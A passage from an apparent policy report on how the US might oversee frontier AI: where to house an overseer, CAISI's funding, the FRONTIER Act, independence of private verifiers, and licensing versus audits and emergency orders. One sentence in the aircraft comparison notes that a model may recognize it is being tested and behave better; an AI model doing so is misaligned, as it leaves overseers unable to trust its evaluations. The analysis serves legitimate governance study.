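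2. Treasury chooses a lead agency with relevant expertise, and the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat from the buyer. The members consider this threat together with the American company's weak points and the damage that could result.
3. The committee has 45 days for its review. If any voting member still sees an unresolved threat, an investigation of up to 45 more days follows, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances.
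4. The committee clears the deal, negotiates conditions with the companies or refers the case to the President. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and has 15 days to decide.

A case that used all this time would take 120 days, more than twice the seven weeks that a leading AI model typically stays ahead. An AI committee could have shorter deadlines, but its members would still have to agree or send the dispute to the President.

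The main advantage of this model is that experts on weapons, hacking and trade can take part without leaving their own agencies. The committee can also approve a deal with conditions, much as the senators wanted to license some models only for vetted customers. The AGORA copy of the framework calls for other agencies to lend experts to the overseer wherever Congress puts it, so any of the four homes could have some of the same access to expertise.

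However, CFIUS depends on incentives that would work badly for AI. Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal is usually safe from later review, whereas the President can force a buyer to sell the company years after an unreviewed deal. An AI overseer couldn't promise to leave a model alone after clearing it, because new tools or further training can make the model more dangerous. It also couldn't undo an open-weight release, so it would need notice before every release.

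The government already shares some AI testing among agencies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop the order's classified tests. An interagency overseer could take over those tests, but they cover only cyber capabilities and don't help with tracking chips or inspecting developers.

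### Commerce, Energy or a new agency

| Home | Hardware | Development | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency body | Members' records, if they share them | Members could monitor agreed conditions | Members' weapons experts, but no common laboratory |
| Commerce | Export licenses and investigators | No corps of AI security inspectors | CAISI's testers, with weapons secrets held elsewhere |
| Energy | Experience running very large computers, but no tracking of chip sales | Long experience protecting secret research | National laboratories and nuclear weapons knowledge |
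| New agency | Whatever Congress provides | Whatever Congress provides | Whatever Congress provides |

The Commerce Department is the most prepared, because its Bureau of Industry and Security already tracks chips and CAISI already tests models. But the department also promotes American industry, and its record on chips has raised doubts about its independence. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case. The FRONTIER Act would let the same official who oversees chip exports issue emergency orders against AI developers.

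The Energy Department would be better at the parts of oversight that Commerce finds hardest. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, so its staff know how to protect valuable research from foreign governments. Its statisticians also collect data on electricity use, which could help it find large data centers. But it too has interests besides oversight, since it has offered federal land for AI data centers.

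Congress has dealt with such a conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the Energy Department's predecessors, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A new AI agency could likewise concentrate on safety and cover all three stages, but it would be difficult to start. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and it could take over staff and duties from existing bank regulators. An AI agency would have far fewer existing staff to draw on, and developers might release several generations of models while it recruited.

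For this reason, a new agency seems a good choice for the long term but a poor one for the first years. Congress could start the work in Commerce, require Energy and the NSA to lend staff, and set a date for deciding whether to move it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would divide the work similarly. Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it would probably need help from other agencies with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the reviews would also cover.

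### How ready are the existing bodies?

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If an expert cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, that budget would pay for 40 experts and leave nothing for computing power or secure offices.

CAISI also lacks a law of its own. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Obernolte that would provide one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but Obernolte told a hearing in July that it would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat,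 Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

CAISI needs experts as well as money, and those experts can easily earn more in the private sector. At the same hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". Short appointments would bring in people who know the latest methods, but a tester who hopes to return to industry may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Frequent departures also leave an agency with less experience. By August 2026, CAISI had lost two of its leaders, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

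A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would also have CAISI track how much AI systems are helping to build their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

In 2025, AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, roughly eight or nine times CAISI's budget. The larger budget probably helps explain why AISI has published much more about unreleased models. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so developers could stop cooperating if its findings became too inconvenient.

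The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, and the Commission can withdraw one from the market. But in 2025 the Office had only about 125 staff for all its work, which includes promoting AI research and industry as well as safety. That year it also sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Contractors can run tests, but the Office needs its own experts to decide whether the results justify restricting a model.

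A budget of $100 million a year would probably be modest for an American overseer, since AISI spends nearly that much without tracking chips, inspecting companies or enforcing a law.

### An office created by a definition

The FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on an office that it does little to set up. The July text creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its list of definitions, which says only that the Secretary of Commerce will appoint this official. The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Within 180 days of enactment, the new one would have to:

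- set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- write the rules for licensing and supervising verification organizations
- define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties
- open confidential channels for reports on incidents and catastrophic risks

The first three require notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency normally publishes a proposal and considers public comments before issuing a final rule. Commerce took more than ten months after President Biden's October 2023 executive order just to propose its reporting rule, even though it had an established bureau to write the rule. The new office might get help from the rest of the department, but it would probably miss some of the deadlines.

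Some delays would also postpone developers' duties. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organization within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one able to take on the work. If that license came nine months after enactment, they would have until month 21. If the office never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin, but the bill's preemption clause would still stop states from requiring similar checks.

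The office would still have a lot to read after the rules were finished. With ten large developers, five of them very large, it would normally receive 40 summaries of internal-use risks and at least ten assessments by verification organizations each year, plus any incident reports. The bill requires it to review all the summaries and the developers' incident reports.

The July text provides no money or special hiring authority for any of this. The office could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The July text also doesn't mention CAISI, which had a prominent place in the June draft's opening subtitle, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The June draft reportedly also authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts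 more than the usual federal salaries.

Losing the $100 million authorization matters somewhat less than it seems, because an authorization only permits spending. Congress would still have had to provide the money in an annual spending law, and it could fund the new office the same way. But competitive salaries would probably need special authority, and an office that depends on yearly funding is vulnerable if Congress loses interest.

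Broader fees could solve much of this. If ten large developers split $100 million a year equally, each would pay $10 million. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be at most about 3% of its average yearly AI spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress should set the fees by a fixed formula so that a company can't threaten to withhold payment after a strict decision.

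It is unclear whether Representative Trahan's November revisions would fix the problem, since Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full text had not appeared. The changes Lau and colleagues describe don't include funding. Two of the revisions, corrective orders and assigned evaluators, would probably increase the office's workload.

### Can private verifiers be independent?

Private verifiers could do some of the work that a small public office can't. They can offer higher salaries and hire specialists faster, and several firms might find problems that a single government team would miss. The FRONTIER Act would let them subcontract parts of an assessment, for example to a group of biologists, who would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules.

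The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers. Its Nat Purser praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though she also wanted improvements. She told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, verifiers will need more skill and access over time. Gottheimer doubts that verifiers can replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

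The more basic concern is that companies would pay for their own reviews. For the yearly audit, the bill prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But a developer could hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The bill has no specific rule on payment for verification organizations, which make the more important judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough. It leaves conflicts of interest mostly to the Under Secretary's regulations.

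The bill gives verification organizations a reason to report problems. If a model they verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, they lose their license, unless they identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This rule might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

Good evidence from pollution auditing shows that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with audits of industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others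 repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Trahan's plan for assigned evaluators would adopt part of this design, and a common fund paid for by fees on developers could add another. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI models than for smoke samples, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

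There may also be too few qualified firms for random assignment to make much difference. Irregular, for example, already tests models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. If the market stayed small, the government would have to do more of the assessments itself.

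The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. But someone in the office would have to notice that a report looked wrong and judge which of two conflicting assessments was better. The government would therefore still need some technical experts of its own, though private verifiers could reduce the number.

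## Should release require a license, or are reports, audits and emergency orders enough?

A licensing system requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe enough before releasing it, while a system of reports, audits and emergency orders allows the release unless the government shows that the model is dangerous.

Licensing and emergency orders should lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but they differ when it isn't. Suppose experts see a 30% chance that a model would really help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that had to prove the model harmless to get a license would fail, and the model would stay off the market. The model would stay on sale if the government instead had to prove it was probably dangerous before ordering it withdrawn, because a 30% chance doesn't meet that standard.

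The name of a rule doesn't always show who has the burden of proof. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the government weighs each pesticide's benefits against its costs before registering it.

### One model under both systems

Suppose a very large developer has a new model that diagnoses failed virus experiments better than most specialists. Nobody knows whether it could guide a beginner through the laboratory work, and a trial to find out would take months. The developer wants to sell access now and publish the weights in six months.

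The table follows this model through the four senators' framework of April 2024 and through the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Step | Tiered license | Frameworks, audits and emergency orders |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer must notify the overseer. If it doesn't, it breaks the law, but the run can still go ahead. | The developer publishes a framework with its own danger thresholds. Nobody has to announce the run. |
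| Worrying test result | The developer must show that its safeguards are adequate. If it does nothing, it can't release the model. | The developer applies its framework and reports the risk. If the result is below its threshold, it can continue. |
| Paid service | The overseer must approve. If it doesn't decide, the model stays off the market. | The developer decides and publishes a report. If the government does nothing, customers get the model. |
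| Doubts after release | The overseer checks that the developer stays within its license. If nobody checks, sales continue. | A verification organization judges the precautions. If the developer rejects its advice, sales continue. |
| New evidence of danger | The overseer could narrow or withdraw the license, if Congress gave it that power. | Commerce must show an imminent catastrophic risk. If it doesn't act, sales continue. |
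| Publishing the weights | The developer needs a license for wider release. If the overseer doesn't decide, the weights stay private. | The developer publishes a new report. If Commerce hasn't acted by then, nobody can recall the weights. |

If the regulator had too few staff, a licensing system would delay new models, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them go on sale without anyone in government having examined them.

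Commerce might struggle to justify an emergency order against this model. It would not have to prove that an attack was coming, and a 30% chance that the dangerous ability is real might well count as a "material" risk. The "imminent" requirement would be harder to meet, because the developer could argue that nobody is known to be planning an attack and that months of sales have passed without harm.

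The U.S. Senate bill of December 2024 falls between the two systems. The government would have had to act to stop a release, but it would have needed to find only that the developer hadn't reduced the risk enough, which is easier than proving that the model is dangerous.

The senators' licensing framework sets no standard of proof, so an overseer could keep asking for a laboratory trial with a real pathogen, which nobody can run safely. A licensing law would have to specify what evidence is enough, such as a trial with a harmless virus.

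### The case for a license

Advocates of licensing argue that the threat of lawsuits can't deter a catastrophe. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that these tools fail when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, so the government has to act beforehand.

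The article cites a planned stock offering that would value Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion. Suppose a company worth that much releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $2 billion, even if a court can trace the pandemic to the model. The company therefore has a financial reason to spend too little on safety.

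A developer may also have financial reasons not to delay a release. According to the article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and it can't cancel about 80% of that. A company with such commitments needs revenue from new models, and its safety staff may find it hard to argue for a delay.

The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) would require the developer to prove that a model is safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Independent auditors could prohibit the release if they found a serious unresolved risk. Besides requiring a license, the Institute would make developers of the most advanced models pay for harm even if they had been careful. The net-benefit test seems unnecessarily hard, because an overseer would have to predict a general-purpose model's effects on the whole economy.

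Requiring a license also gives developers a reason to test their models. If a developer can release a model unless the government steps in, running a test with worrying results gives officials a reason to act, and the developer can avoid that by not running the test. A developer that needs approval can't sell the model until it has done the tests, though it will still prefer tests it expects to pass. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, addresses this by having the regulator set the requirements during training. The developer then plans an experiment for each requirement, so it can't choose the tests after seeing the results.

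All these arguments assume that models could make a catastrophe more likely. Guha and colleagues doubted this in 2024 because Wikipedia gave much the same pointers on making a pandemic virus as students had got from chatbots in 2023. That comparison is now out of date, given newer models' scores on expert biology tests. Guha and colleagues also suggest that stricter rules for laboratories and suppliers of biological materials might prevent more harm than rules for models. That remains a good reason to adopt such rules, but it does little to justify leaving models unregulated, because either kind of control may fail.

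### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes further than the senators' framework. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent superintelligence, would turn the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, into an independent agency that issued three kinds of license:

- A **training license** for developers planning a run above 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage risks in development and deployment, and how they would shut the system down.
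- A **compute license** for cloud companies and data centers with more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
- An **application license** for anyone building a product on a licensed model. They would declare its purpose, and approval would be automatic if the product was much like one already licensed and no more capable.

The compute license would cover very small operators. About 100 H100 chips can perform 10^17 operations per second, and at 40% of that speed they would need nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Many universities and ordinary companies would therefore need a license for hardware that couldn't train a covered model in any useful time. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was a thousand times higher.

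The application license could keep a company from getting a model approved as a tutoring tool, for example, and then selling it for laboratory work. But it would also cover a huge number of small businesses, and reviewing their license requests would leave an agency less time for the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

ControlAI doesn't list a separate license for releasing a model. If the suspicion about the imagined model arose only after training, the regulator would have to rely on the training license's conditions, the application licenses, or a proposed board that could order dangerous models to be shut down. Even this strict system would therefore need something like an emergency order.

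ControlAI would also prohibit some abilities in models of any size, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems. The second prohibition would stop leading developers from using AI to improve other AI systems, as they already do in their research. These rules seem closer to a ban on some kinds of AI than to a license, because no evidence of safety would lift them.

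### Can anyone set a passing grade?

Guha and colleagues argue that tests before sale work best when they resemble the way people will use a product. Crash tests, for example, imitate common accidents. A frontier model has no single use, so it is unclear what a regulator should test.

A narrow license partly answers this objection. The senators' overseer would have checked only safeguards against four dangers, not whether a model was safe for medicine or teaching, which gives testers something definite to measure. The limits of current tests also don't favor either system. Tests that can't show a model is safe often can't show it is dangerous either, so they put whichever side must prove its case at a disadvantage.

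A licensing law would also have to deal with frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe planned updates so that the first approval covers them. An AI overseer could likewise approve routine fixes in advance and require a new review for training that makes a model more capable.

Licensing delays are harder to avoid. Guha and colleagues report that from 1986 to 1992, the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application. By 2018, a standard review took 10.1 months, but researchers suspect that the FDA saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. If the leading AI model stays ahead for about seven weeks, a new model could take the lead six times during a 10-month review.

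Congress could set a short deadline for licensing decisions, but it would also have to say what happens when the overseer misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through when the overseer is busy, and automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing. The default could depend on the type of release. A paid service could go ahead after the deadline, since the developer can still withdraw it, while a release of open weights would have to wait for a decision.

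*Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper (Koonin, 2026), objects more broadly that American rules can't stop other countries from developing capable models, and that slowing only Western developers would give the lead to governments with less accountability. Koonin would instead require frontier labs to keep detailed records for a government body that could order them to reduce risks. His argument is strong against rules meant to control AI worldwide, but weaker against a license to sell in the United States, which foreign companies would also need. Such a license wouldn't, however, stop Americans from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

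### Would a license protect the largest companies?

A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. If each review cost the developer $10 million, it would add 1% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion, but about 14% to those of a company spending $70 million, which is what Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 for renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, where one study estimated the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. Much of that pays for research a company would need even without a regulator, so the figure overstates the cost of approval.

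A high threshold would exempt most small companies, and the overseer could base its fees on company size. Neither measure would help a start-up that was about to cross the threshold and couldn't afford to wait for a decision.

Audits can create a bottleneck too. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from September 2026, warns that a shortage of approved assessors can have the same effect as a ban. The danger seems smaller under the FRONTIER Act because a developer doesn't need its assessor's approval to release a model.

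Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, can happen under either system. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A captured licensing agency could do more damage than a captured emergency office because it could block competitors' models as well as approve those of the companies it favors. A panel of commissioners from both parties, serving staggered terms, would lead ControlAI's proposed agency. This would protect the agency from control by a single president, but it could still depend on the industry for expertise.

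Companies can also influence the law before any regulator exists. According to the newsletter, OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic's bill would regulate Anthropic itself. In 2026 both companies were promoting systems without a release license, although one might expect large developers to ask for licensing if it mainly protected them.

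### Open weights and free speech

Licensing would be hardest on open-weight developers, who would have to prove more before release. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) argues that open-source work had produced most of the recent progress in AI safety, and that requiring prior approval for everything would be extremely burdensome. It favors independent audits of the leading labs. Guha and colleagues add that openness helps outsiders find flaws, as it has in cybersecurity.

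An overseer could reduce the loss by giving researchers supervised access to models it won't license for open release. But someone would have to choose the researchers, and people with unpopular ideas might be refused. The higher standard of proof still seems justified for the most dangerous models, since their release can't be undone.

Publishing weights may also be a form of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that approval regulation for AI would generally be constitutional. This seems likely for a paid service, where the government is regulating what a product does for customers, but less certain for open weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect it. If courts applied that rule to model weights, the government would have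 the burden of proof. The constitutional objection is therefore strongest for open weights, where the safety argument for a license is also strongest. But courts might reject the comparison between weights and films.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

**Drugs.** In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. That law resembled the December 2024 bill. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress extended the time to 180 days, required trials to show that a drug works, and stopped letting companies start selling a drug if the FDA had not responded. These changes brought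 the law closer to the senators' framework.

The comparison with drugs holds because customers can't judge the danger themselves and the company can pay for the tests. But as Koonin notes, a drug is a single product with a known chemical composition. Drug trials can also estimate how often side effects will occur by studying patients like those who will take the drug, whereas nobody can recruit a representative sample of the terrorists who might misuse a model. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model could harm people who never used it.

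**Aircraft.** *Certified Safe* takes most of its design from the FAA, which checks a new type of aircraft in stages. The AI regulator would first authorize training, then agree on the requirements and tests, and finally issue a document stating how the developer may deploy the model. The staged process would suit AI because waiting until the end is risky and expensive. *Certified Safe* also points to aviation's record, with only two deaths in American commercial flights from 2010 until it appeared in 2024. (A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but it involved a military helicopter, not a fault in the airliner's design.)

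Such a record depends on a science that doesn't exist for AI. Engineers understand what makes a wing break and can test it under greater loads than it will meet in flight. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better.

A nuclear reactor needs a license before it can operate, because an accident could harm many people who have no say in how the company runs it. The same reasoning applies to a frontier model, even one that a developer uses only internally. Koonin argues that the comparison fails because nuclear work needs special materials and facilities, while anyone can copy a model in seconds. He is right that finished weights are easy to copy. But his claim that training leaves no unique trace is too strong, at least for frontier models, because large clusters are visible and a cloud provider can often tell training from other work.

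Nuclear power shows how licensing can come close to a ban. US regulators approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, though high building costs and weak demand were partly responsible. An AI licensing law would still need some way for regulators to find out if its requirements had become impossible to meet.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Many AI companies once supported licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to the Senate in 2023. By June 2026, he was saying that President Trump's order for voluntary testing "gets the balance right", according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide whether to stop a model. It would also let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic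 quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

The Trump administration briefly seemed to move toward licensing. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared a planned executive order to the FDA about three weeks before Trump was due to sign it. On May 21, Trump postponed the signing, saying the order "could have been a blocker". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's adviser David Sacks had each spoken to him in the preceding hours. Görgen thinks the FDA comparison never fit, because the draft was already voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. In July, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).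 By then, the Commerce Department had used export law to impose a temporary license requirement on Anthropic.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had proposed licensing developers in 2023, introduced a different bill in 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The model would not need a passing grade to be released. The government would therefore get evidence for a later licensing law without first having to decide what counts as safe.

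*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that U.S. Representative Sam Liccardo saw the most agreement on disclosure and outside audits, which both large developers and safety advocates supported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that developers could disclose much more at little cost, but acknowledged the criticism that disclosure alone doesn't hold anyone accountable.

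Several events made oversight more popular in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos had already unsettled the White House before the summer's unauthorized cyberattacks. In a September AP poll, after the attacks, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In December, a new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all frontier development.

These events gave less support to a release license specifically. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, so it is a better argument for oversight during development. Mythos is a better argument for licensing, because the danger was in what customers might do with it. But Anthropic had held it back without a government order, so people who trust the companies and people who don't could both cite it to support their view.
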